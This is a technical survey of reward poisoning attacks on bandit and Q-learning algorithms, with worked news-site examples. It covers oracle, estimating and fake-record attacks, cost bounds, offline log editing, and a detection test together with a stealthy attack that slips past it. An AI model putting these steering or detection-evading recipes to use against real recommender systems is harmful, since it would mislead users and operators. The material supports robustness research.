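# Reward poisoning attacks on stochastic bandits and reinforcement learning agents

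## The learners, the attacker and the ways of counting cost

Reward poisoning is an attack that alters the rewards a learning algorithm learns from. The algorithm tries actions, receives a reward for each, which is a number measuring how well it went, and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Websites use such algorithms to pick news articles, advertisements and search results, and researchers have proposed them for allocating medical treatment. The standard versions do not check whether a reward is genuine, so anyone who can change the rewards can change what the algorithm does.

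*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a news site. Each time a reader arrives, the site shows one article and records a reward of 1 if the reader clicks and 0 if not. The goal is to get as many clicks as possible, but the site gets no feedback on the articles it didn't show.

### The bandit problem and three ways to play it

Suppose the site has two articles. Out of every hundred readers, ten would click on article A and four on article B, but the site has neither figure. Showing B loses it 0.06 of a click on average, and yet it cannot establish that A is better without showing both. This is a stochastic multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from casino slot machines. The options are arms, and to choose one is to pull it. "Stochastic" means that each arm pays out from a fixed probability distribution. In general there are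 K arms, arm a has an unknown mean reward μ_a, and a pull of it in round t yields

r_t = μ_a + η_t,

where η_t is random noise with mean zero. Most proofs assume noise of size σ (the technical term is σ-sub-Gaussian), which means roughly that large deviations are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks, always satisfy this with σ = ½.

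Regret measures how well a learner does over T rounds, the horizon. It is the reward the learner loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, write it as

R(T) = Σ_a (μ_best − μ_a) · E[N_a(T)],

where N_a(T) is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a. A site that showed B 1,700 times in 10,000 rounds would have a regret of 1,700 × 0.06 = 102 clicks. If regret grows more slowly than T, which mathematicians write as o(T), the loss per round falls to zero, and the learner is a no-regret learner. Attackers exploit exactly this virtue: make the wrong arm look best, and a no-regret learner will settle on it.

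Three algorithms recur throughout the literature. The simplest, ε-greedy, pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, except that with a small probability ε_t it pulls a random arm in case the averages are misleading. This probability usually shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With ε_t = 1/t, the site would make about ten random choices in its first 10,000 rounds.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, uses no randomness. It adds to each arm's average a bonus that is large when the arm has had few pulls, and it pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, chose to attack, that total is

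μ̂_a(t−1) + 3σ √( log t / N_a(t−1) ),

where μ̂_a is the average reward observed from arm a. On the news site, if both averages sit at their true values, the totals for A and B balance around round 10,000 when the site has shown A about 8,300 times and B about 1,700 times: 0.10 plus a bonus of 0.05 against 0.04 plus a bonus of 0.11. Because log t keeps creeping upwards, UCB never abandons B altogether. It returns to it at longer and longer intervals.

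Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean. In every round it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. When the noise is normal with σ = 1, the distribution for arm a is also normal, with centre μ̂_a and variance 1/N_a. An arm with few pulls therefore has a wide distribution and sometimes gets the highest draw by chance.

All three use the average reward of each arm, which an attacker can shift by altering rewards. A real site also has some information about each reader. A contextual bandit receives this information (the context) before each choice and estimates how each arm's reward depends on it. Ma and colleagues studied the common case in which that dependence is linear.

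### When an action changes what comes next

In a bandit, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options. Often it does: a reader who has just finished a long political piece may want another, or may leave. Reinforcement learning covers such cases with a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (say, what the reader has read so far on this visit), a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy assigns an action to each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

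r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. Not every study discounts. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, also treat learners that maximise average reward per step, which suits tasks with no natural end, such as managing an inventory.

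The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ],

with the expectation over the next state s′. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state follows. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q* in each state.

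A learner that lacks R and P cannot solve this equation directly, so Q-learning approximates the solution from experience. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, usually acts on the table in the ε-greedy way, and after each step revises the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ],

where α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the entry. This is the learner that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, set out to attack. The formula makes the opening plain. An attacker who adds δ to one reward shifts the entry by αδ at once. The error can then spread, because the entries for earlier states take their maximum over this one. A bandit is the special case with a single state and no future to count.

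### The attack protocol

Jun and colleagues set out the sequence of moves that most later work on online attacks follows. In each round:

1. The learner pulls an arm a_t.
2. The world produces the genuine reward r_t.
3. The attacker sees both a_t and r_t, and picks a change δ_t, which may be zero.
4. The learner receives r_t + δ_t, has no sign that anything is wrong, and updates.

The attacker has a target arm, here article B. The gap Δ_i of any other arm i is the amount by which its true mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it does not; for article A it is 0.06. An attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target in all but o(T) rounds and the attacker's cost is also o(T). In a Markov decision process, the attacker has a target policy instead of a target arm, and the world in step 2 also produces the next state. Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker alter the transition probabilities as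 well as the rewards, which is called environment poisoning.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets of attack. Poisoning changes the policy itself, whereas many of the best-known attacks happen after training and leave the policy unchanged. In these attacks, an adversary alters a few pixels of what the policy observes to provoke a bad action.

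Jun and colleagues point out that large systems choose arms, collect rewards and update policies in separate modules, so an intruder could take the attacker's position in step 3 by interfering where the system joins each reward to its arm. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider this unrealistic because nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. Their attacker leaves genuine feedback unchanged and adds fake records, each pairing an arm with a reward in the valid range. These records can include feedback on articles that the site never showed.

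### Why it matters that the attacker sees the action first

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, analysed the opposite order of moves, in which the adversary acts before the learner draws its arm. The learner first fixes the probability of pulling each arm, and the world draws a reward for every arm. The adversary can then alter any of these rewards, knowing the probabilities but not which arm the learner will draw.

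*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses a crude attack that lowers the best arm's reward to compare attackers who act after seeing the learner's choice with those who must commit before it. An attacker who sees the choice acts only when the site shows A, which becomes rare as A's average falls. An attacker who commits beforehand has to lower A's reward in every round, because the site might show A in any of them. If the site shows A a thousand times in a million rounds, the first attacker alters A's reward a thousand times and the second a million times.

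Randomness protects a learner from an attacker who must commit to the false rewards before the learner picks an arm. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of a learner and consult the most cautious ones rarely. A copy that the algorithm consults with probability p absorbs, on average, only a fraction p of the falsified rewards. Randomness does not help against an attacker who sees the chosen arm before acting. A deterministic learner such as UCB gains nothing even when the attacker commits first, because the attacker can compute its next pull. Lykouris and colleagues construct a robust algorithm, and Liu and Shroff, who construct an attack that defeats any no-regret algorithm, remark that the difference in timing "leads to opposite results".

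Papers use different labels for the two attackers, and sometimes the same labels for different things. Wang and colleagues speak of "corruption" when the adversary moves first and "attack" when it moves second. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) uses "weak" and "strong" for the same distinction, while Ma and colleagues use those two words for whether the target arm merely wins or wins by a set margin. The 2024 paper also gives an everyday example of the attacker that moves second, a malicious user who looks at the recommendation and then decides what false feedback to give.

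### Four ways of counting cost

The usual measure for bandits is total change, the sum of |δ_t| over all rounds. A second measure, the per-step cap B, requires that |δ_t| never exceed B, however many rounds the attacker changes. Zhang and colleagues adopt this cap for Q-learning and, among the attacks it permits, look for the one that minimizes a third measure, rounds off target, which counts the rounds in which the learner does not yet hold the target policy. The fourth measure is the number of fake records, which suits an attacker who must create an account or stage a visit for each one. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) use only this measure in *Beyond Reward Suppression*.

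On the news site, these counts can differ widely. Suppose the site has shown A 1,000 times and recorded 100 clicks, and the attacker needs to lower A's average to 0.03, just under B's. The attacker can do this by turning 70 clicks into non-clicks, for a total change of 70. The cap on each change must be at least 1, because each reward is either 0 or 1. If the site accepted any number as a reward, a single change of −70 would lower the average by the same amount. The total change would still be 70, but the cap would have to be at least 70. An attacker who can only add fake records needs 2,334 non-clicks to bring the average down to 0.03. The 2025 paper on fake data injection also measures how far each fake reward lies from the arm's true mean, and by that measure this attack totals about 233.

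Even with the same average, the site will take longer to return to A after the fake records. They raise its count of A's displays from 1,000 to 3,334, which reduces UCB's bonus for A to little more than half what it would otherwise be.

The number of rounds off target differs even more from the other measures, because it captures delay but not effort. An attacker who adds a fixed amount to every reward may get the learner to adopt the target policy after a finite number of rounds, while the total change keeps growing in proportion to T. Costs measured in different ways therefore cannot be compared, and an attack with a lower cost than another under one paper's measure may have a higher cost under another paper's.

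Papers that use the same kind of count can also be hard to compare, because they calculate it differently. Lykouris and colleagues count the largest change to any arm in each round, including arms the learner did not pull. Liu and Shroff add up the changes for online attacks but take the square root of the sum of squares for offline ones. Rakhsha and colleagues divide by T in the online case and count changes to transitions as well as rewards, so their totals also depend on how they weight the two.

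### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

The protocol above describes an online attack, which changes feedback round by round as the learner runs. An offline attack alters stored data, or the environment itself, before the learner uses it. Many sites collect clicks during the day and update their policy at night, and Ma and colleagues imagine an intruder who edits the day's rewards before the update. The intruder has all the data at once and can compute the smallest edit that makes the target arm win by a chosen margin, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider the offline problem easier.

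Offline attackers often pursue a narrower goal, too. Liu and Shroff's offline attacker only needs the learner to pull the target in the round after the update. Zeng and colleagues (2026) study an attacker with a more demanding goal and less access. This attacker plants fake records in the log that a site loads at launch and can change nothing afterwards, so genuine clicks gradually dilute the fake ones.

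A white-box attacker knows the environment or the learner's algorithm, and a black-box attacker does not. In most studies the attacker has some mixture of the two kinds of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows everything except future random draws, including the whole Markov decision process, the Q-learning rule and the current table of Q-values. Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the environment but not the algorithm. Jun and colleagues' attacker knows the algorithm but must estimate the arms' mean rewards as the attack proceeds. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the hardest position, starting with neither kind of knowledge and assuming only that the victim is a no-regret learner.

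### Where the idea came from

The mathematics was first developed for benign uses. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considered a teacher giving gold stars, parents who want a child home after school, and a firm offering discounts. Each can add rewards to an agent's environment but cannot force its actions. The added rewards had a limited budget and could not be negative, so punishment was ruled out. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) studied how to induce one policy fixed in advance, which is the problem an attacker with a target policy faces. In 2018 Ma and colleagues turned the idea into an offline attack on contextual bandits, in which the attacker might push a particular article to readers of a particular political leaning. Jun and colleagues, working at the same time, moved the attack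 online and showed that against ε-greedy and UCB the total change it needs grows only logarithmically in T.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Since then, researchers have studied the subject through proofs, simulations, experiments with neural networks and a few observations of deployed systems. A proof covers every learner and environment that meets its assumptions, and only a proof can establish that an attack is impossible. It does not show whether a working news site meets those assumptions. Simulations give numbers where bounds hide their constants, but only for the cases the researchers ran. Jun and colleagues, for instance, simulated two arms with normally distributed rewards. Experiments with neural networks test learners that the theorems do not cover. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove their results for white-box attackers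 in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. They then approximate more complicated tasks by such processes, and caution that the guarantees may not hold for the original task. Field observation can show that people falsify feedback, and how, but there is seldom a record of what the system would have chosen without the false feedback.

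## Proofs that a bandit can be steered at logarithmic cost

The simplest attacker to analyse knows every arm's true mean reward, which a real attacker would not. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. It is a benchmark for attacks that must estimate the means as they go, and the proof that it works contains most of the ideas used in the later proofs.

### The oracle attack

The attacker first chooses a margin m, which can be any positive number. When the learner pulls the target arm, the attacker leaves the reward alone. When the learner pulls any other arm i, the attacker subtracts

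max(μ_i − μ_target + m, 0)

from the reward. For an arm better than the target this is the gap plus the margin, Δ_i + m. The proof that the total change grows no faster than log T goes as follows.

1. Subtracting the same amount from every reward of an arm lowers the arm's mean and leaves the noise as it was. The learner therefore faces an ordinary stochastic bandit, except that the target now has the highest mean and every other arm trails it by at least m.
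2. The learner's performance guarantee applies to this altered bandit. Suppose the guarantee is that regret stays below C log T, where C depends on the arms but not on T. Each pull of a non-target arm adds at least m to the regret, so the learner makes at most (C/m) log T such pulls on average.
3. The attacker pays only for those pulls, and at most Δ_max + m for each, where Δ_max is the largest gap. The expected total change is therefore at most (C/m)(Δ_max + m) log T.

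Such a bound is written O(log T), meaning at most a constant times log T for large T. The argument uses only the learner's regret guarantee and doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its arms. The attack cost is lower against a learner that abandons inferior arms sooner. If the guarantee is only that regret is o(T), the same steps give an attack cost of o(T).

The attacker could instead raise the target's reward by Δ_max + m and leave the other arms alone. The learner would still settle on the target, but the attacker would have to raise the reward on every pull of the target, which means nearly every round. If the attacker stopped, genuine rewards would bring the target's average back down and the learner would switch to another arm. The attack cost is therefore linear in T.

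In a two-armed example, the arms have means 1 and 0, the second arm is the target, and an ε-greedy learner explores uniformly with probability ε_t = min(1, 2/t). If the noise is small enough that the learner picks the target whenever it goes by the averages, it pulls the better arm with probability ½ in each of the first two rounds and 1/t in each later round t. That comes to about 11.6 pulls on average in 10⁵ rounds and 16.2 in 10⁷. With a margin of 0.1, the oracle attack lowers the reward by 1.1 on each of those pulls, so its total cost is about 12.8 over 10⁵ rounds and 17.8 over 10⁷. Raising the target's rewards by 1.1 instead would bring the total to about 110,000 over 10⁵ rounds, because the learner pulls the target in almost every round.

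An attacker who does not know the arms' mean rewards could guess a constant A and subtract it from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap. If A is smaller, some arm still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on that arm. If A is much too large, the attack works but changes rewards more than necessary on arms with small gaps. In a simulation by Jun and colleagues with a gap of 1 over 10,000 rounds, A = 1.2 succeeded. Liu and Shroff let the constant differ between arms and find that each constant must exceed its arm's gap. A constant equal to the gap fails because the two arms then look equally good and the learner keeps pulling both.

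### Attacks that estimate the means

The attacker sees every genuine reward before altering it, and so can keep its own record of the genuine averages. What it needs is a limit on how wrong those averages can be. Jun and colleagues use the confidence width

β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · log( π²KN² / 3δ ) ),

where N is the number of pulls behind an average, K the number of arms and δ the chance of error that the attacker will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the genuine average of every arm stays within β(N) of its true mean in every round. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that an average of N rewards misses its mean by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−Nη²/2σ²). Setting η = β(N) makes that probability 6δ/(π²KN²). Summed over all values of N and all K arms, these probabilities come to exactly δ, because the sum of 1/N² is π²/6.

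With two arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.31 after 1 pull, 0.05 after 100 and 0.002 after 100,000.

Against ε-greedy, the attacker waits until the learner pulls a non-target arm i, and then lowers that reward by the smallest amount that gives

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_target(t) − 2β(N_target(t)),

where μ̂_i is the average that the learner sees. If the average is already low enough, the attacker does nothing. The factor of 2 protects the target's lead from bad luck. The attacker never touches the target's rewards, so the target's average could be β too high at the moment of the cut and β too low later on. It cannot fall further than that, because the width shrinks as pulls accumulate. The target therefore still leads when the learner next consults its averages, and the learner chooses it in every round in which it does not explore.

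That leaves the exploratory pulls, which the attacker cannot prevent. Jun and colleagues prove that the total change on arm i is less than

(Δ_i + β(N_i) + 3β(N_target)) · N_i.

The first term is the gap, which the oracle also pays, and the others are the price of not knowing the means. For the usual schedule, with ε_t proportional to 1/t, the number of pulls N_i is proportional to log T. Because N·β(N) grows only about as fast as √N, the whole cost is of order

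(Σ_i Δ_i) · log T + σK√(log T),

leaving out factors of log log T. In the two-arm example, with σ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, twelve pulls of the better arm would cost this attacker just under 14 at most. The oracle would pay 13.2. The attacker does not need to know the exploration schedule, although the schedule determines what it pays.

Jun and colleagues simulated this attack with ε_t = 1/t. The attack cost, averaged over 1,000 trials of 10⁵ rounds, grew linearly with log t, and grew faster for larger gaps. When the gap and the noise were both 0.1, the learner pulled the inferior target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

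### The same idea against UCB

UCB needs a larger lead, because its growing bonus soon brings back an arm that trails only slightly. The attacker therefore adds a margin m to the rule and lowers each non-target reward just enough to give

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_target(t−1) − 2β(N_target(t−1)) − m.

The attacker leaves the first K rounds alone, in which UCB tries each arm once. After that, UCB returns to arm i only when its bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i), exceeds m. Solving for N_i shows that the learner pulls the arm at most

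2 + (9σ²/m²) · log T

times. If m equals σ, that allows up to 147 stray pulls of each non-target arm in 10⁷ rounds, and the total cost is of order (Σ_i Δ_i + σK) · log T. The noise now multiplies log T, where in the attack on ε-greedy it multiplied only the square root.

A wider margin requires larger reward reductions but fewer of them. An attacker who knows T in advance can balance the two with a margin of about σ√(log T). The bound on pulls of each non-target arm then drops to 11 at any horizon, and the cost is of order Kσ√(log T), plus a contribution from the gaps that no longer grows with T. This improves on the oracle attack with a fixed margin, though an oracle that tunes its margin to UCB and the horizon achieves the same √(log T) rate. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who does not know T could match this rate, and whether any attack could do better than log T in general.

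In their 10⁷-round simulations of UCB, the learner pulled the target arm in all but 2 rounds under attack and in only 156 rounds without it. Most of the attack cost came near the start, when the attacker lowered the better arm's average so far that UCB rarely returned to it. The attack rule concentrates the cost there because the attacker must allow for the most uncertainty when the target has been pulled only once or twice.

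### One attack for any good learner

Both of these attacks fit a particular algorithm. Liu and Shroff asked what an attacker could do without knowing which algorithm the learner runs, and answered by imitating the oracle. Their estimating attack, ACE, replaces the unknown gap with a deliberately high estimate. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

μ̂⁰_i − μ̂⁰_target + β(N_i) + β(N_target),

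or nothing if this is negative. Here μ̂⁰ stands for the genuine averages, which the learner never sees. In the two-arm example, with σ = 0.1, the first cut would be about 1.6. After ten pulls of the better arm and several thousand of the target, it would be about 1.14, close to the true gap of 1.

The proof combines the confidence width with the oracle argument. As long as all the averages stay within their widths, each cut is at least as large as the true gap, so no rival looks better than the target. Each cut is also at most Δ_i + 4β(1). If the learner's regret is O(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner pulls the target in all but o(T) rounds, and the total change is at most of order

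Σ_i (Δ_i + 4β(1)) · log T.

The step that applies the logarithmic regret guarantee is less secure than the rest, because the guarantee assumes fixed means, whereas here the cuts shrink towards the true gap as the estimates sharpen. The target's lead over each rival therefore shrinks towards zero. Since learners need more pulls to separate arms with closer means, the number of stray pulls could outgrow log T. Adding a fixed margin m to every cut, as the oracle does, would keep the lead from vanishing but increase the total cut by m per stray pull.

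Liu and Shroff compared their attack with those of Jun and colleagues on a two-armed bandit with noise of 0.1, over 10⁵ rounds. Liu and Shroff's attack had a slightly higher cost against ε-greedy and a much higher cost against UCB, because it works without knowing which algorithm the bandit uses.

They describe the theorem as the first proof that no good bandit algorithm is immune to an online attack that sees the learner's choices. A good algorithm here is one whose regret grows logarithmically without an attack. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, restates a more general result by He and colleagues that covers other learners. If an algorithm has regret R(T) without an attack, some attacker with a budget of order R(T) can make its regret linear. A learner can therefore raise the budget an attacker needs only by performing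 worse without an attack, and Wang and colleagues have built one that raises it to order √T.

An attacker may also have to avoid detection. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a simple test that the learner can use to detect tampering. After each pull, the learner draws an interval of width β(N) on either side of the arm's average. If nobody has tampered with the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ all of an arm's intervals contain its true mean and therefore overlap. The attack of Jun and colleagues on UCB does not alter an arm's first reward but then lowers the average far below it, so the early and late intervals can fail to overlap.

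The three prove that an attack on UCB or ε-greedy is very unlikely to succeed undetected if the first reward the learner records exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1). If the excess is smaller, they construct an attack that escapes the alarm and still costs O(log T). In the two-arm example β(1) is 0.31 and the gap is 1, so a learner that tried the better arm first would almost certainly catch any attack that worked. The paper does not cover what the learner should do once the alarm goes off, and some randomised learners remain open to attacks that nearly always succeed without triggering it.

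### Editing a stored log

Liu and Shroff's offline attacker edits the stored rewards from T rounds, when the number of times the learner pulled each arm is already fixed. The attacker looks for the changes with the smallest sum of squares that make the learner pull the target arm in the next round.

For ε-greedy, the target's average must exceed every other arm's average by a small amount ξ. For UCB, the target's average plus bonus must exceed every other arm's by ξ. An average is a sum of rewards divided by a fixed count, so each condition is linear in the changes to the rewards. Minimising a sum of squares under linear conditions is a quadratic program, a standard problem that software solves quickly. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower each other arm's rewards until its condition holds.

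Thompson sampling is harder to attack because the learner draws at random, and the probability that the target has the highest draw is an integral that is hard to work with. Liu and Shroff instead require that the probabilities of each rival beating the target sum to at most δ, which guarantees that the target has the highest draw with probability at least 1 − δ. The conditions are then convex, so an attack can still be computed efficiently, though it may not be the one that changes the rewards least.

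With two arms, the optimal attack on ε-greedy can be worked out by hand. Suppose the log holds n₁ rewards from the better arm and n₂ from the target, and the attacker has to close a difference of D between their averages. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers every reward of the better arm by D·n₂/(n₁ + n₂) and raises every reward of the target by D·n₁/(n₁ + n₂). If the better arm has 990 rewards averaging 1 and the target has 10 averaging 0, the attacker lowers each of the 990 by 0.01 and raises each of the 10 by 0.99. Raising the target's rewards closes nearly all of the gap, although the same strategy required prohibitively large total changes online. Here the attacker has only ten target rewards to raise, because it needs the target to win only once.

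Liu and Shroff measure the effort as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards, divided by the same quantity for the original rewards. In the example, this is 10%. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms, noise of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds of data. The target arm had a mean of 0, and the other means were random numbers between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded, with an effort under 10% against ε-greedy, 2% against UCB and 5% against Thompson sampling.

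The figure for UCB is probably low because UCB pulls the arm with the highest total, which keeps the totals close together, so a small change is enough to make any arm's total the highest. This closeness also suggests that the attack's effect would be brief, but the theorems do not establish how long the learner would stay with the target once genuine rewards resumed.

### The cheapest attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling

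Zuo settled both questions that Jun and colleagues had left open. The argument starts with an attacker who knows the horizon T, a case that an early version of the paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020), explains most simply. Once an arm has been pulled, its UCB bonus never exceeds 3σ√(log T) within T rounds. The attacker therefore cuts the reward from each rival's first pull by enough to put the rival's average more than 3σ√(log T) below the target's. The bonus can't close that gap, so the learner never pulls the rival again. Each rival i needs only this one cut, of about Δ_i + 3σ√(log T), which is about 2.2 in the two-arm example with σ = 0.1 and T = 10⁷. The attack requires a learner that accepts any number as a reward, and the news site accepts only clicks of 0 or 1.

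Without knowledge of T, the attacker cannot compute the depth of that cut. Zuo's solution is to make the required lead grow very quickly with the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. When the learner pulls a rival i for the N_i-th time, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to give

μ̂_i(t) ≤ μ̂_target(t) − 2β(N_target(t)) − 3σ·exp(N_i(t)).

The bonus grows like √(log t), and the lead is multiplied by e at every pull, so the lead soon wins. Once N_i reaches ½ log log t, the exponential term is at least 3σ√(log t), which is more than the bonus can ever be by round t. The learner therefore pulls each rival at most ½ log log T times, rounded up. That is 2 for any realistic horizon, since a third pull would require more than 10²³ rounds. The total change is of order

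Kσ√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i,

again leaving out factors of log log T. Each gap enters the bill a couple of times at most, however long the learner runs.

The same method works against Thompson sampling, which Jun and colleagues had not analysed. The attacker uses a lead of 4·exp(N_i) plus a constant, and the cost is of order K√(log T) + Σ_i Δ_i plus a term that does not depend on T. Here σ does not multiply √(log T), because the version of Thompson sampling that Zuo attacks draws its values with variance 1/N_i whatever the true noise, so less noisy rewards do not make its draws narrower.

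Zuo tested the attacks on two arms over 10⁶ rounds and ran the UCB attack of Jun and colleagues for comparison. With a gap of 1, the average total change was as follows.

| Noise σ | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

In every trial of the new attacks, the learner pulled the better arm at most twice. The gap between the arms had little effect on the cost of Zuo's attack. With σ = 0.1, widening the gap from 0.1 to 2 raised that cost by only slightly more than the gap grew, from 1.3 to 3.6, while the cost of the older attack rose from 23.6 to 247.3. Thompson sampling had the higher attack cost of the two learners when the noise was low and the lower cost when it was high, as the formulas predict.

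### Why no attack on them can be much cheaper

An attack that steers a learner gives an upper bound on the cost of doing so. To show that this bound is nearly tight, Zuo proves lower bounds that hold for every attacker, including one who knows the horizon. The proofs assume two arms with normally distributed rewards, where the target arm has the lower mean.

For UCB the argument looks at the last round in which the learner pulled the target. At that moment, the target's total was at least as high as the rival's. The target has had a great many pulls by then, so its bonus is close to zero. If the rival has had N pulls, the attacker must have dragged its average down by about Δ + 3σ√(log T / N), and dragging an average of N rewards down by that much takes a total change of

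N·(Δ + 3σ√(log T / N)) = NΔ + 3σ√(N·log T).

This increases with N, so the attacker does best when the learner pulls the rival only once. Even then, the total change to the rewards must be at least on the order of σ√(log T). In the formal version, which allows for random error in the averages, an attack with a total change of less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 fails with probability 0.9, meaning that the learner pulls the better arm in more than one round in 26.

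The cost of Zuo's attack therefore grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to a factor of log log T, but the constants are far apart. With a gap and noise of 1 and T = 10⁶, the lower bound is about 0.8, while the attack in the table had a cost of 15.9. The theorem does not rule out an attack whose cost is several times lower at any given horizon.

The bound for Thompson sampling has the same form. An attacker whose total cost is at most Δ + 0.1√(log T) fails with probability of about 0.8. The learner draws from a distribution with long tails, so even after the attacker lowers the better arm's rewards by that much, the arm has at least a T^(−0.1) chance of the highest draw in each round. The learner therefore pulls it more than T^0.8 times over the middle part of the run, and nearly all of these pulls return genuine rewards. These dilute the altered rewards until the better arm's average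 recovers.

### Why UCB is cheaper to attack than ε-greedy

The lower bound on attack cost for ε-greedy is of order Δ log T. If the learner explores each arm with probability c/t in round t, an attacker whose cost is at most cΔ log T / 6 fails with probability 0.8, and the learner pulls the better arm in more than a quarter of the rounds. The attack by Jun and colleagues has a cost of order log T, so it is essentially the best possible against ε-greedy, though not against UCB.

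The difference comes from why each learner returns to an arm that looks bad. UCB chooses arms based on its data, so one large reduction in an arm's reward lowers its average enough that the learner stops pulling it, and no genuine rewards arrive to correct the average. The attacker then only has to offset the slow growth of the exploration bonus, which is √(log T). ε-greedy explores at random, at a rate that doesn't depend on how bad an arm looks. Each of these visits yields a genuine reward that averages Δ more than the target's, and the attacker has to cancel that excess.

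In the two-arm example, the ε-greedy learner pulls the better arm about 16 times in 10⁷ rounds, for a total reward of about 16. To keep that arm's average at or below the target's 0, the attacker must remove about 16 in total, whether in one large early cut or in several smaller ones. Against UCB with σ = 0.1, however, a single cut of 2.2 is enough.

UCB's disadvantage is in how the attack cost grows with T, and at a fixed horizon it depends on the noise. With σ = 1 instead of 0.1, the single cut rises to about 13, because the bonus the attacker must overcome is ten times larger. The disadvantage also depends on the attacker knowing the algorithm. In Liu and Shroff's simulations, their all-purpose attack had a higher cost against UCB than against ε-greedy or Thompson sampling. That attack lowers the better arm's reward by little more than the gap each time, so the arm looks only slightly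 worse than the target and UCB keeps pulling it.

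## Proofs for bandits when the attacker is restricted or the arms are related

The attack by Jun and colleagues and its successors steer a learner at logarithmic attack cost, but their proofs assume that the attacker sees every choice and can replace the resulting reward with any number. They also assume that the arms are unrelated, so false rewards for one arm don't change the learner's estimates of the others. Without these assumptions, the attack cost usually rises, and for some targets no attack has o(T) cost.

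### Fake records added during learning

The attacker in Zeng and colleagues (2025) can only add fake records, with rewards between r_min and r_max, the lowest and highest rewards the system accepts. The learner treats a fake record like a real one, so it updates the arm's average, adds one to the arm's count and advances the round number. The attack succeeds if the learner actually pulls the target arm in all but o(T) rounds, while the number of fake records and the total distance of their rewards from the arms' true means are both o(T).

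Against UCB, the attacker deals with each rival i as follows.

1. It waits until the learner has pulled arm i log T / c² times, where c is a number of the attacker's choosing.
2. It works out a level L = μ̂_target − 2β(N_target) − 3σc, where β is the confidence width that Jun and colleagues use.
3. It adds fake records of arm i with reward r_min until the arm's average drops to L.

The wait shrinks the exploration bonus. After log T / c² pulls, the bonus 3σ√(log t / N_i) cannot exceed 3σc before round T, so the rival's total stays at or below μ̂_target − 2β(N_target). With high probability the target's average never falls that low, and UCB does not return to the rival. The number of fake records needed is

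n_i = (μ̂_i − L) / (L − r_min) · log T / c².

Over a million rounds with c = 0.2, the attacker waits for 346 pulls. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the rival averages 0.7. The attacker then adds 462 fake rewards of zero if L = 0.3, about 4,500 if L = 0.05, and about 24,000 if L = 0.01. The number rises quickly because each added zero lowers the average by less as the average nears zero. For a fixed L, the number of fake rewards grows only as log T.

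The attack cannot work if L is at or below r_min. The theorem rules this out by assuming that r_min is less than μ_target − 3β(1) − 3σc, where β(1) is the confidence width after a single pull. A site that records clicks and sets σ = ½ cannot meet this assumption, because 3β(1) is then more than 3 and a click rate is at most 1. Zeng and colleagues note that it is enough for L to exceed r_min when the attacker strikes, which is a weaker condition. L may exceed r_min once the target has had enough pulls for β to shrink.

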